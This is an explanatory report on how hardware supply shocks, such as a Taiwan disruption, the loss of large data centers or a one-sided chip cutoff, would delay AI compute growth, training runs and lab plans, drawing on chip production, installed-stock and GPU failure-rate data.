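# How hardware supply shocks would affect AI progress and race dynamics

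## Why AI progress depends on a steady supply of new chips

A hardware supply shock is a sudden loss of the specialized chips that developers use to build and run AI systems, or of the data centers that house those chips. An earthquake or a blockade in Taiwan could cause one, as could an attack on several large data centers or a government order that cuts a rival country off from new chips. Such a shock might slow the most advanced AI development, acting as an unplanned pause. It might also intensify racing, in which companies or states cut safety work or take risks to avoid falling behind a rival. Which effect would be stronger is an open question, and any answer has to start with how firms make the chips, how many exist and how fast new ones arrive.

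### What developers do with chips

Compute is the processing power used to train, study and run AI systems. It comes from AI chips (also called "accelerators"), such as Nvidia's data-center GPUs or Google's TPUs, which perform the massive parallel arithmetic that AI models require. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry's hardware, divides a developer's compute among training, research and inference (*Our estimates of how much computing power is used*). In a training run, thousands of chips work together for weeks to produce one model. Research means the many smaller experiments a lab runs to work out what to train and how. Inference means running a finished model to serve users or do work.

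Large training runs don't necessarily use most of a lab's chips. *Epoch AI's top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* summarizes media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to neither inference nor training runs. A lab short of chips can therefore choose whether to tighten limits on its users, run fewer experiments, or make its next model smaller.

AI progress has nonetheless come with the use of more and more chips. OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, on an estimated 10,000 Nvidia chips and GPT-4, released in 2023, on a reported 25,000 of a newer type, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). The company later planned a supercomputer with 400,000 even newer chips. IAPS cites an estimate that about 40% of the growth in training compute came from using more chips, about 27% from better chips, and the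 remaining third from longer training runs. So roughly two thirds of the growth depended on the manufacture and delivery of new hardware.

Chips also become outdated for training frontier models, which are those at or near the best capability of their day. According to figures in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the median time between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it is 3.9 years. Frontier labs, the developers that train these models, therefore need a steady supply of newer chips as well as more chips in total.

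AI progress would not necessarily stop if chip deliveries did. Companies can research and train new models on a fixed amount of compute, as Josh You argues in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). But their compute would stop growing, and they have come to rely on rapid growth. The compute used in frontier training runs has been rising four- or fivefold a year.

### From silicon wafer to data center

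Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design AI chips but leave most of the manufacturing to others. A cutting-edge design takes a year or longer to complete. The designer then sends files describing the circuit's physical layout to a fabrication plant, or fab.

The fab works on wafers, thin discs of very pure silicon about 30 centimeters across. Machines coat a wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shine ultraviolet light on it through a patterned mask, and etch away the material that the pattern leaves exposed. They repeat this, with other treatments in between, over hundreds of steps, until the wafer carries transistors and the metal wiring that connects them. Another plant then usually cuts the wafer into small rectangles, which for an AI chip are the logic dies that do the arithmetic. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that the finest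 patterns require.

Fabrication is almost as concentrated. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (May 2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, whoever designed them, and most of its plants are in Taiwan. The main exception is the Chinese company Huawei, which builds its Ascend chips through a separate manufacturing chain because US export controls restricted its access to TSMC. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of 2025's AI chips at roughly 6%.

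The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in AI chips comes from other firms. AI chips use HBM because the speed at which they can run a trained model depends heavily on how quickly data move through memory. Manufacturers make it by stacking dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of phones and computers, and connecting them with vertical channels through the silicon. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate the business.

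Advanced packaging connects logic and memory chips in a single unit. Nearly every major AI chip uses TSMC's version, Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate (CoWoS). In an Nvidia H100, TSMC places the processor alongside six stacks of HBM on a shared base that carries signals between them. TSMC already makes advanced logic chips in Arizona, but *TSMC Risk*, an essay in the technology newsletter Stratechery, notes that in early 2026 these chips still had to go back to Taiwan for packaging and testing. The Arizona plant therefore offers less protection against a disruption in Taiwan than its location suggests.

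Manufacturers then mount the finished chips in servers, and operators install the servers in data centers that can power and cool them. Control is less concentrated at this stage, but Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together still owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

Chips take months to get from the fab to a working data center, so the effects of a supply shock would be delayed. Epoch AI's production estimates assume a lag of 12 weeks between making the logic and selling the chip, and 8 weeks for HBM and packaging. Installation adds more time. The cloud company CoreWeave reported about three months between delivery and use in May 2025, but only weeks by the end of that year. If Taiwan's fabs stopped tomorrow, deliveries would probably continue for two or three months, and data centers would keep bringing new chips online for somewhat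 longer. The effects of a restart would be delayed just as long.

### Why output cannot rise quickly

In May 2026, the AI chip industry had almost no idle machines that could make up for lost production. TSMC's production lines for 3-nanometer chips, which the newest AI processors use, ran at around 70% of capacity in early 2025. CNAS reports that they have run near and even above 100% since late 2025, because TSMC pushes machines past their planned output and puts off maintenance. Customers have booked production of the next generation, 2-nanometer chips, through 2028, as well as the whole output of a fourth Arizona fab where construction had not yet begun.

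A new fab takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer. Much of that time goes into the clean rooms, where a speck of dust can ruin chips. In January 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, put the construction time at two to three years. He expected the $52–56 billion that TSMC planned to invest that year to add almost nothing to supply in 2026 and a little in 2027, with the significant increase coming in 2028 and 2029.

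Chip manufacturers were slow to expand after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 signaled growing demand. TSMC's capital spending fell in both 2023 and 2024, and the big memory makers spent less in those years than in 2022. Past losses explain much of this caution. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, carmakers canceled chip orders, then could not get chips when demand returned. Buyers began placing double orders to secure their share, and manufacturers expanded to meet these inflated orders, which left them with excess capacity and large losses. Memory makers have been through such cycles repeatedly, and bankruptcies and mergers have reduced the number of significant producers from more than 20 in the 1990s to three.

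TSMC has reason to be cautious about expanding, because nearly all of its costs are in plants and machines, and these costs do not fall when customers disappear. When asked whether demand for AI was real, Wei answered, "I'm also very nervous about it." Stratechery argues that TSMC in effect shifts the risk to its customers, who lose revenue when they cannot get enough chips, and that only a serious competitor would make it build faster. Chip manufacturers would probably be similarly cautious after a supply shock, since a company that thought the resulting price spike was temporary would have little reason to start a plant that opens three years later.

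For a while the AI industry got around these limits by taking capacity from other products. It outbid phone makers for TSMC's wafers and bought a growing share of the world's DRAM. There is now less capacity left to take. AI already accounts for the majority of DRAM demand, and a gigabyte of HBM uses three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, so each gigabyte of HBM displaces three to four gigabytes that could have gone into phones and laptops. Some DRAM prices rose by more than 600% in 2025. Much of the remaining capacity is committed under long-term contracts and can't be bought at any price. Taking capacity from phones also wouldn't help in the event that worries people most, a disruption to TSMC's production in Taiwan, because TSMC makes both phone chips and AI chips.

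Supply grows only as fast as its slowest part, which keeps changing. It was packaging in 2023, electric power for data centers in 2024 and 2025, and chips and memory in 2026. CNAS uses the shortage to argue for tighter export controls, and much of its evidence consists of remarks by executives who would like more chips. However, figures on factory use and the 2026 rental prices of older chips support those remarks. Power also remains a limit. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports the International Energy Agency's finding that electricity production and distribution barely keep up with the growth of AI data centers. Access to power affects how much a chip shortage would hurt an operator. Every missing chip hurts an operator with empty data halls that already have power, while one waiting for a grid connection could lose some deliveries with little effect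 at first.

### How much compute exists

Since AI chips differ greatly in computing power, analysts count them in a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the figure for Nvidia's H100. A seventh-generation Google TPU counts as about 2.3 H100e. The unit is based on chips' specifications, and their real performance can differ.

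By this measure, manufacturers had sold roughly 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. The number of physical chips also happened to be about 20 million. The installed stock, meaning all AI chips in working order at a given time, was smaller because some chips had yet to go into service. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100e were operating if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. Most of the database's 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two. The database also does not subtract retired chips, but this probably changes the total little because so many of the chips are recent.

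Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that new supply, the compute that manufacturers deliver in a given period, has grown about 2.5 times per year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. Growth was faster in 2023, at roughly six times, when the success of ChatGPT set off a surge of buying. Growth may have slowed further since then, but the trend is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, whose sales are not yet in the data. An older estimate, from January 2026, put growth at 3.3 times per year since 2022, but it measures the accumulated stock of compute instead of new deliveries and includes the 2023 surge.

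Growth this fast keeps the stock very young. If deliveries have risen 2.5-fold every year for a long time, the total delivered up to a year ago is 1/2.5, or 40%, of the total delivered to date, and the other 60% is less than a year old. In 2025 the stock tripled, so two thirds of it had arrived within twelve months. A year without new chips would therefore deprive AI developers of more than half of the compute they had expected to have by the end of that year, which is far more disruptive than a year without new ships or cars, most of which are years old.

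### Three kinds of shock

Shocks differ in what disappears. Developers may lose new supply, or part of the installed stock, or one group of them may lose access to chips that others can still get. A worked case for each makes it possible to put numbers on the effects:

- **The Taiwan case:** 90% of new AI chips worldwide fail to arrive for one year. The size reflects TSMC's position, and the remaining tenth leaves room for Huawei's separate chain and a little production elsewhere. Every existing chip keeps running, so the loss builds up month by month.
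- **The data-center case:** the world loses 10% of the installed stock at once, while new supply continues. The loss is at its worst on the first day. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* survey covers 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI compute, or about half a percent each on average, so a loss of this size means some 20 average sites, or fewer if the largest go. Measured against everything sold by the end of 2025, a tenth is 2 million H100e. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped that much in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page.
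- **The one-sided case:** one country's developers lose access to new chips and their rivals do not. World totals may barely move, but the distance between the two sides does. They start far apart: since 2022, about 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself.

A real crisis could combine these cases. For example, a war over Taiwan might stop TSMC's deliveries to everyone while Huawei's supply chain kept working, which would mix the first case with elements of the third.

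The AI industry has not yet had a loss on the scale of the Taiwan case or the data-center case, so the evidence about the effects of such a loss is indirect. It includes calculations from the stock of chips and deliveries, records of how often chips fail, and prices during cryptocurrency booms and the AI industry's own shortages. Ownership data indicate who could withstand a shortage. US export controls on China are the closest thing to an experiment, because they restrict only one side. The other evidence consists of statistical studies of how far better methods can replace compute, surveys of researchers who have too little of it, strategic theory about rival states, and forecasts.

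## How far a loss of chips or data centers would set total compute back

The most useful way to measure the damage from a supply shock is in time, as how much later the world would reach a given amount of compute because of the shock. The number of missing chips means little by itself because the world's stock of AI chips grows so fast. Simple arithmetic gives a first estimate of the delay.

### Turning a loss into a delay

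Call the installed stock S, and suppose that it grows by a factor g every year. A shock leaves the world with less compute than it had planned to have by that date. The delay is the time that normal growth would need to cover the difference:

delay in years = ln(planned stock / actual stock) / ln g

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If the stock normally doubles every year and a shock leaves the world with half the stock it had planned, the delay is one year.

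A reasonable value for g is 2.5, Epoch AI's figure for the yearly growth of new supply. When new supply grows steadily for long enough, the total stock grows at the same rate. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* supports this value, reporting that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year.

### A year with a tenth of the usual chips

In the Taiwan case, the supply of new AI chips is 90% below the expected level for one year. Without the shock, the stock would have grown from S to 2.5S, an increase of 1.5S. Instead it grows by only 0.15S and ends the year at 1.15S, or 46% of what it would have been. The delay is ln(2.5/1.15) / ln 2.5 = 0.85 years, or about 10 months.

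If the bad year had started at the end of 2025, cumulative sales would have risen from 20 million H100e to 23 million by the end of 2026, instead of to 50 million.

Total compute falls almost a month further behind with each month of the outage. It is 2.7 months behind after three months and 5.3 months behind after six.

The delay after the outage depends on how production recovers. If production returns to the level it would have reached without the outage, manufacturers deliver 3.75S in the second year, and the stock reaches 4.9S instead of 6.25S. The delay shrinks to about three months, and after one more year to about five weeks. Manufacturers never make up the missing chips, but the loss becomes small relative to the growing stock.

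If production instead restarts at its pre-shock level and grows from there, manufacturers deliver only 1.5S in the second year, the amount they would have delivered in the first without the shock. The stock reaches 2.65S, and the world is 11 months behind. All later production also comes a year late, so the delay rises toward 12 months and stays there unless production grows faster than it did before the shock.

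| Case | When | Planned stock | Actual stock | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan case | End of the year with few new chips | 2.5S | 1.15S | 10 months |
| Taiwan case, production back on its old trend | One year later | 6.25S | 4.9S | 3 months |
| Taiwan case, production restarts at its pre-shock level | One year later | 6.25S | 2.65S | 11 months |
| Data-center case | Day of the loss | S | 0.9S | 6 weeks |
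| Data-center case | One year later | 2.5S | 2.4S | 16 days |

The fast recovery is a demanding assumption because factories would have to come back with two and a half times their pre-shock output, which requires all the planned expansion to go ahead during the outage. That might happen if a blockade stopped ships but left builders and equipment suppliers free to work. If TSMC could also keep making chips and store them, the delay would mostly disappear once shipping resumed.

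A war or an earthquake that damaged the fabs would probably also stop the expansion of production. The slow recovery would then be more realistic, and it could even be optimistic, since a new fab takes two to four years to build. If deliveries stayed at a tenth of the planned amount for two years instead of one, the world would end up about a year and a half behind. Most of the lasting harm in the Taiwan case therefore comes from the interrupted growth of production rather than from the chips lost during the outage.

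### Losing a tenth of the chips in use

In the data-center case, the world loses 10% of its installed stock in one day and new chips keep coming. The formula gives an initial delay of ln(1/0.9) / ln 2.5 = 0.115 years, or six weeks. The delay shrinks to 16 days after one year, when the stock is 2.4 times its original size instead of 2.5 times, and to six days after two years.

The loss matters less over time because its size is fixed while total compute keeps growing. Intact old chips also become a smaller share of the total for the same reason. Epoch AI calculated that, with total compute growing 2.3 times per year, Nvidia's older chip generations tend to make up less than half of the company's cumulative compute about four years after their introduction.

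A disaster would have to destroy 54% of all AI chips to set the world's AI compute back 10 months in a single day. A year of the Taiwan case would set the total back further than losing all the sites in Epoch AI's survey, which together hold about 44% of the world's AI compute.

The six-week figure assumes that there are powered buildings ready for the replacement chips. Destroying a data center also destroys its grid connection and cooling equipment, and the largest new sites take up to two years to go from empty land to operation. If operators were already short of powered buildings, some new chips would sit in storage, and the loss would fade more slowly than the formula implies.

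In the one-sided case, developers who receive no new chips stay at S instead of reaching the 2.5S they had planned, so each year of the cutoff puts them another year behind their own plans.

### How much depends on the growth rate

In the Taiwan case, the delay is about 10 months for any growth rate g between 2 and 3.3 per year, where 3.3 is Epoch AI's older estimate. When almost no chips arrive, the stock barely grows, so the delay must be close to the length of the outage.

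The data-center case is more sensitive to the growth rate. The initial delay is less than five weeks if the stock grows 3.3-fold a year, eight weeks if it doubles, and three months if it grows 50%. The slower rates matter because the present pace may not last. Spending on AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, and Epoch AI sees no guarantee that it will keep growing rapidly after that.

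Peak operations per second also understate how much some users would lose if a generation of chips were missing. The November entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that capacity for running AI agents, measured by an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year, much faster than raw compute. At that rate, a year of the Taiwan case would leave the world with 30% of the agent capacity it had planned for, compared with 46% of the raw compute. The delay would still be about 10 months.

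*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), an earlier projection, offers a check on these growth rates. It estimated chip supply for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years. Dean expected chips to become 1.35 times as efficient each year and factories to produce 1.65 times as much, for combined growth of about 2.25 times a year. The projected stock was 18 million H100e at the end of 2025, 40 million a year later and 100 million at the end of 2027.

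The first number lies between Epoch AI's estimates of the compute sold and the compute running at that date. The second looks low, since 20 million growing 2.5-fold is 50 million, but the difference is well within the uncertainty of the estimates. At Dean's growth rate, the Taiwan case still causes a delay of 10 months, and the data-center case causes a delay of nearly seven weeks.

Dean was less accurate about what would limit production. Dean thought a wafer shortage was very unlikely for the next three years, because AI chips had used at most 3% of TSMC's most advanced production lines in 2023 and some of those lines had spare capacity. By 2026 TSMC's 3-nanometer lines were full. With no idle lines to switch to AI chips, TSMC would have to build new capacity to recover from a shock, which is another reason to take the slow recovery seriously.

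The formula also leaves out chips that fail and are not replaced. If 5% of the stock failed during the year of the Taiwan case, the delay would grow by two to three weeks. Better algorithms, however, could make up for some of the missing compute.

Panic buying is harder to quantify. The calculation counts every delivered chip as in use, but frightened buyers might order more than they need and keep the surplus in reserve, in which case less compute would be in use than the formula implies. Firms that saw the shock coming could also stockpile chips beforehand, which would reduce the effect on them but leave fewer chips for everyone else.

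### What fewer chips do to a training run

The length of a training run follows from another short formula:

run time = total operations / (number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilization)

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's theoretical speed that a developer achieves. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes a utilization of 0.15 to 0.35 for the main stage of training. It assumes a lower utilization for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error, because the chips spend much of that stage generating the model's attempts.

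For example, Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 operations, and listed it as the largest known training run. An H100 can perform at most 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second in 16-bit format. At a utilization of 0.3, a cluster of 200,000 H100s would need about 98 days to complete a run of that size.

Halving the number of chips doubles the length of the run to 195 days. If the lab loses half its chips midway through the run, the second half takes twice as long, and the whole run takes about 146 days.

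The lab could instead finish on the planned date with half the operations. If frontier training runs grow fivefold per year, the lab could have done a run of half the size about five months earlier. Waiting is therefore better for a 98-day run, because it delays the result by a little over three months, though it also ties up the cluster and pushes back whatever the lab wanted to train next.

A lab that loses chips has some room to get more computation from the rest. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, an H100's peak speed in an 8-bit format is 1,979 trillion operations per second, which is twice its 16-bit speed. But major labs already use 8-bit formats widely in training, so many of them already have this gain. Raising utilization from 0.15 to 0.3 would also help, by as much as doubling the number of chips.

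Utilization could also fall after a shock. Chips in a training run constantly exchange results, so a lab that had to train across several distant data centers would lose time to communication. Dean noted that OpenAI rented from at least three providers and doubted that its separate sites were connected well enough to support a larger run than its biggest single cluster could.

Destroying a data center can interrupt a training run that is already underway. In the Taiwan case, current runs keep their chips, and the loss affects later runs instead. If a lab wanted to follow its 98-day run with one five times as large a year later, but its total compute had grown by only 15%, most of the increase would have to come from something other than that growth.

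### Where a lab could find the missing compute

A lab that lost chips could make up much of the shortfall for a final training run with compute from its other work. Denain and Wu compared what three companies spent on compute for research and development with what they spent on the final training runs of released models. The final runs accounted for about 10% at OpenAI in 2024, or about $500 million of $5 billion. At two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12% and 23%. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and models that the companies never released.

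OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If final training runs still made up a tenth of the R&D half, they took about 5% of the company's compute over the year. If that compute were all used within three months, it would occupy a fifth of the company's chips during that time. Final runs' share of computing operations was probably somewhat higher, because these estimates measure spending and labs keep their chips busier in final runs than in experiments.

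Dean's forecast assumed much less slack, with a leading lab in 2024 using 40% of its compute for training runs, 33% for serving users, 20% for synthetic data and only 4% for experiments. Some of the disagreement comes from definitions, since Dean counted attempts at future models as training. But Dean described this part of the forecast as a best guess, while Denain and Wu could use the spending that MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed when they went public. Denain and Wu's estimate therefore deserves more weight, even though it covers only three companies.

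If they are right, a company that loses chips can protect one important run by cutting its other work only slightly more. Epoch AI's median estimate is that OpenAI had access to about 1.74 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. Suppose it was using 200,000 of them for a training run and then lost half of its total. To keep the run at full size, it would have to cut compute for everything else by 57% instead of 50%.

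A cut of that size would still hurt, and a lab would have to decide where to make it. Inference revenue pays for the chips, and labs have little idle capacity. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, seemed to be growing much faster than supply. A lab that moved chips from inference to training would have to turn away paying customers or serve them more slowly.

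Cutting experiments would be less visible from outside, but it would hurt the lab later. Experiments show which ideas are worth using in a large run, so a lab that cuts them may finish its current model on time but have fewer tested ideas for the next one. This harm may be growing. Dean expected experiments to take 35% of a leading lab's compute by the end of 2027, more than training runs, because AI systems would supply plenty of research labor but the compute to test their ideas would be scarce.

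A lab can also take compute from other users. The five best-supplied frontier labs (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI) had an estimated 6.1 million H100e in total at the end of 2025, based on the sum of their median estimates. That was between 38% and about half of the world's operating compute, depending on how long chips take to install. Epoch AI thinks the rest went to smaller developers, to companies running freely downloadable models, and to uses such as recommendation systems, image and video generation, biology and robotics.

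AI developers already own some of this compute. About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, and in mid-2025 outside analysts estimated that Meta used about half of its own to choose which posts and advertisements to show. Developers can also rent compute from rivals. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, which has about 300,000 H100e, and part of the neighboring Colossus 2. The price was up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic had spent on all its compute in 2025.

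In the Taiwan case, one rich lab might still grow its compute on schedule, but the frontier as a whole could not. OpenAI quadrupled its compute in both 2024 and 2025. If it had tried to do so again in a year when the world's operating stock grew only from 16 million to 18.4 million H100e, it would have needed 7 million, or 38% of the total. OpenAI and Anthropic together would have needed 64%, which would have displaced a large part of the AI economy. For all five labs to quadruple, they would have needed more than 24 million H100e, which is more than the world would have had.

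Leading labs are also becoming less able to offset a shock by displacing other users. In an example from Epoch AI, two leading labs that together start with 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. The labs would then have few other users left to displace, so a shock to new supply would affect their training plans almost in full.

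### What the loss of one site would do

Destroying Colossus 2, the largest AI data center in November 2026, would set the world's total compute back by about two weeks, assuming that total had kept growing at 2.5 times per year. Epoch AI had projected that Colossus 2 would reach 1.1 million H100e in July. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* implies a similar figure, since it lists 81,000 H100e for that Chinese data center and equates this with 7% of Colossus 2. The world had 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025 and, at the assumed growth rate, would have had about 35 million by November 2026, of which Colossus 2 would hold a little over 3%.

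Losing about three such sites would match the loss in the data-center case. Meta's Prometheus and OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, were each due to reach about 1 million H100e by November, so losing those two and Colossus 2 would come close.

Construction plans don't show much of an increase in the largest site's share of total compute, even though the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since 2024, while new supply doubles every nine. Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million H100e at the start of 2028, or about 4% of the roughly 100 million that would exist by then at the current growth rate.

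Individual labs are much more exposed than the world as a whole. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had about 500,000 of its estimated 1.2 million H100e at Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana. Losing the campus would have cut its compute by about 40%. If its compute was quadrupling every year, the loss would have set it back between four and five months, compared with less than two weeks for the world. Anthropic has since added chips at other sites, but New Carlisle has grown too, so it may still depend on the campus almost as much.

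SpaceXAI was more vulnerable. Its two Memphis data centers held about 550,000 of its estimated 615,000 H100e, so a long regional blackout could have taken nearly 90% of its compute offline at once.

A training run at a single site stops if that site goes down, however small the site's share of world compute. The lab can continue from the last saved copy of the model if it kept one elsewhere and can find another cluster of similar size. By the end of May 2026, at least a dozen sites in Epoch AI's data had 200,000 H100e or more, enough for the 98-day run in the example above. OpenAI was using four of them and could have moved a run by interrupting other work. SpaceXAI had only Colossus 2 after renting out Colossus 1, and would have had to ask a competitor or a cloud company for capacity.

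## How long installed AI chips last without replacements

The delays calculated so far assume that every installed chip keeps working. But some would fail, and operators could not replace them during a production halt. These failures would add to the loss of new supply, by an amount that depends on how long AI chips last.

Published estimates of how long AI chips last range from one year to more than eight, largely because people use "lifespan" for three different things. A chip's physical life ends when it breaks for good. Its economic life ends when an operator would earn more by giving its power and floor space to a newer chip. Its life at the frontier ends when developers stop using that design to train leading models. During a production halt, only physical failure necessarily removes compute, because the other two endings mostly happen when better chips arrive.

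### Where the 9% figure comes from

A widely quoted failure rate, 9% a year, comes from a single training run. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists the causes of all 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of that work, about one every three hours. Meta attributed 148 of them to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If each of those 220 interruptions meant one dead chip, then

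annual failure rate = (220 / 16,384) × (365 / 54) = 9.1%

Shilov's Tom's Hardware article, *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, gives an annual failure rate of 9% and multiplies it by three to get 27% over three years. Compounding gives 25%, because each year's failures come only from the chips that are still working.

The annual rate depends slightly on which faults are counted. Including Meta's smaller classes of GPU fault, such as errors in the processor's on-chip memory, raises the count to 268 and the rate to 11%. Meta's table also lists faulty GPUs as 30.1% of the interruptions, although 148 out of 419 is 35%. The counts add up correctly, so the percentage is probably wrong. If it were right, the annual rate would be about 8%.

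The assumption that every interruption killed a chip matters far more. Only three interruptions in the 54 days needed significant work by Meta's staff, and automation handled the rest. That alone doesn't show that the chips survived, because automation can also swap a broken server for a spare.

### Why an interruption is not always a dead chip

In a conventional training run all the GPUs work in lockstep, so one fault stops thousands of them even if it damages nothing. A memory error can crash a program but leave the GPU able to run it again, and a brief network fault can make a program hang on healthy hardware. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites two estimates of how often a restart is enough. At ByteDance, restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures across 19 large training jobs. In a study of 256 GPUs, restarts could resolve 73%. These figures are too far apart to give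 a correction factor for failure counts, and they cover failures of every kind. Many of the failures that a restart can't fix need only a reset or a repair.

Error counts can be a misleading guide to how many GPUs need replacing. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 855 days of logs from Delta, a computing cluster at the University of Illinois. Delta's 848 A100 and A40 GPUs produced 63,253 errors, an average of about 75 each, but a single GPU accounted for 99% of the most common kind. Resetting the GPU or rebooting its server cleared most of the others. Only six GPUs (0.7%) had double-bit memory errors, which hardware cannot correct. Most of those errors appeared during testing, and the operators probably replaced the affected GPUs. Delta's chips were used lightly, though. Its A100s were busy about half the time, and its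 newest chips, of the H100 generation, had barely entered service.

*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik et al., 2024) studied 24,000 A100s in two Meta research clusters over 11 months. The larger cluster had 6.50 failures per 1,000 server-days and the smaller one had 2.34. Each server holds eight GPUs, so if every failure had destroyed one GPU, the larger cluster would have lost 30% of its GPUs in a year. But some failures came from a driver bug, problems connecting to file systems, and bad network links on a handful of servers. The larger cluster's failure rate ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 per 1,000 server-days within the year as such problems came and went.

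The number of GPUs that technicians physically replaced would be much better evidence, but Kokolis and colleagues don't report it. They say only that technicians swapped GPUs about three times as often in the larger cluster as in the smaller one, possibly because its work strained them more.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. HBM caused 155 of the 678 interruptions and faulty GPU processors caused 50. Assuming eight GPUs per server, the Llama 3 method gives an annual GPU fault rate of about 3%. Counting every fault in PCIe-connected devices as a GPU fault raises the rate to 5%, but this is an overestimate because some of those devices were storage drives. Processor faults had once been the top cause of interruptions, and Meta reduced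 them partly by quickly isolating malfunctioning GPUs.

However, Salpekar and colleagues also expect a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, which again works out at 9% a year if the mix of causes is the same. Meta's own data therefore support both ends of the range, but both are rates of interruptions rather than of dead chips.

These failure rates may be too high or too low. New hardware tends to have problems that engineers later fix, so a rate from a chip's first year or two in service may be too high for the rest of its life. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports this pattern in a Meta fleet of AMD MI350X chips, where the training-failure rate fell by more than half from its peak. The rates may be too low because interruption counts miss chips that engineers remove before they can stop a job. Newer GPUs also have more memory that can fail. Kim and colleagues cite a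 production study in which H100s had uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often as A100s.

On balance, 9% looks like a cautious figure for permanent losses, and something nearer 3% is plausible.

### What a supercomputer recorded over seven years

Large AI fleets are too young to show what happens to old chips. The best substitute is the Titan supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which ran from 2012 to 2019 with 18,688 Nvidia GPUs. *SSH-Net* (2026) uses a cleaned version of Titan's records to follow 19,319 GPUs until their first failure, if any. Memory errors were the first failure for 3,093 GPUs, and 1,127 first failed by "falling off the bus", meaning the server could no longer reach them. Together, these failures affected 22% of the GPUs over nearly seven years. The original study, *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, covers more than 100,000 years of combined GPU service,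 which suggests about four first failures per 100 GPUs per year.

That average covers a sharp change in 2016, when GPUs that had run for about four years began to fail because one resistor on their circuit boards was corroding. The laboratory had to rework the boards. Failures were more common among GPUs that ran hotter or did more work. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* looks at the survival curves for the best-cooled section of Titan's cabinets, where more than 95% of the GPUs survived three years. After six years, more than 90% of those in the coolest positions were still working, compared with a little over 60% of those in the hottest.

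A constant annual failure rate is a simplification, because a shared defect can appear after years of good service and affect thousands of chips of the same design. The world's AI compute depends on a small number of designs. Oak Ridge could still get replacement parts, but operators might not be able to during a production halt.

### The dispute over one to three years

The claim that AI chips last only one to three years has a weak source. Shilov took it from Tech Fund, an anonymous investor on Twitter, who was quoting an unnamed AI architect at Alphabet, Google's parent company. The architect supposedly said that GPUs in heavy use last one or two years, three at most. Shilov could not verify the speaker's identity, and Google strongly denied the remarks, according to GIXtools' *Do data center CPUs have shorter lifespans?*. Goedecke thinks the quotation probably came from a service that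 pays industry insiders hundreds of dollars an hour for interviews, which would give them an incentive to sound confident.

Shilov's article also contains the 9% figure, but the two are inconsistent. At a constant annual failure rate of 9%, it would take more than seven years for half of the chips to fail.

The evidence for long lives is better, but much of it comes from companies that benefit from it. Goedecke notes that Google has reported running eight-year-old TPUs at full utilization. In February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said that it had never retired a server with A100s, a chip that Nvidia first shipped in 2020. Neither statement includes the number of chips that failed. Goedecke concedes that Amazon might be replacing failed A100s from a stock of unused ones.

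Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, defends the one-to-three-year range in *Lifespan of AI Chips* with the same anonymous quotation and an economic argument. The argument is that Nvidia's Blackwell chips run trained models four to five times as fast as H100s, so a three-year-old chip may be obsolete even if it works. Kshirsagar criticizes companies for spreading the cost of chips over five or six years in their accounts, which makes their yearly costs look lower.

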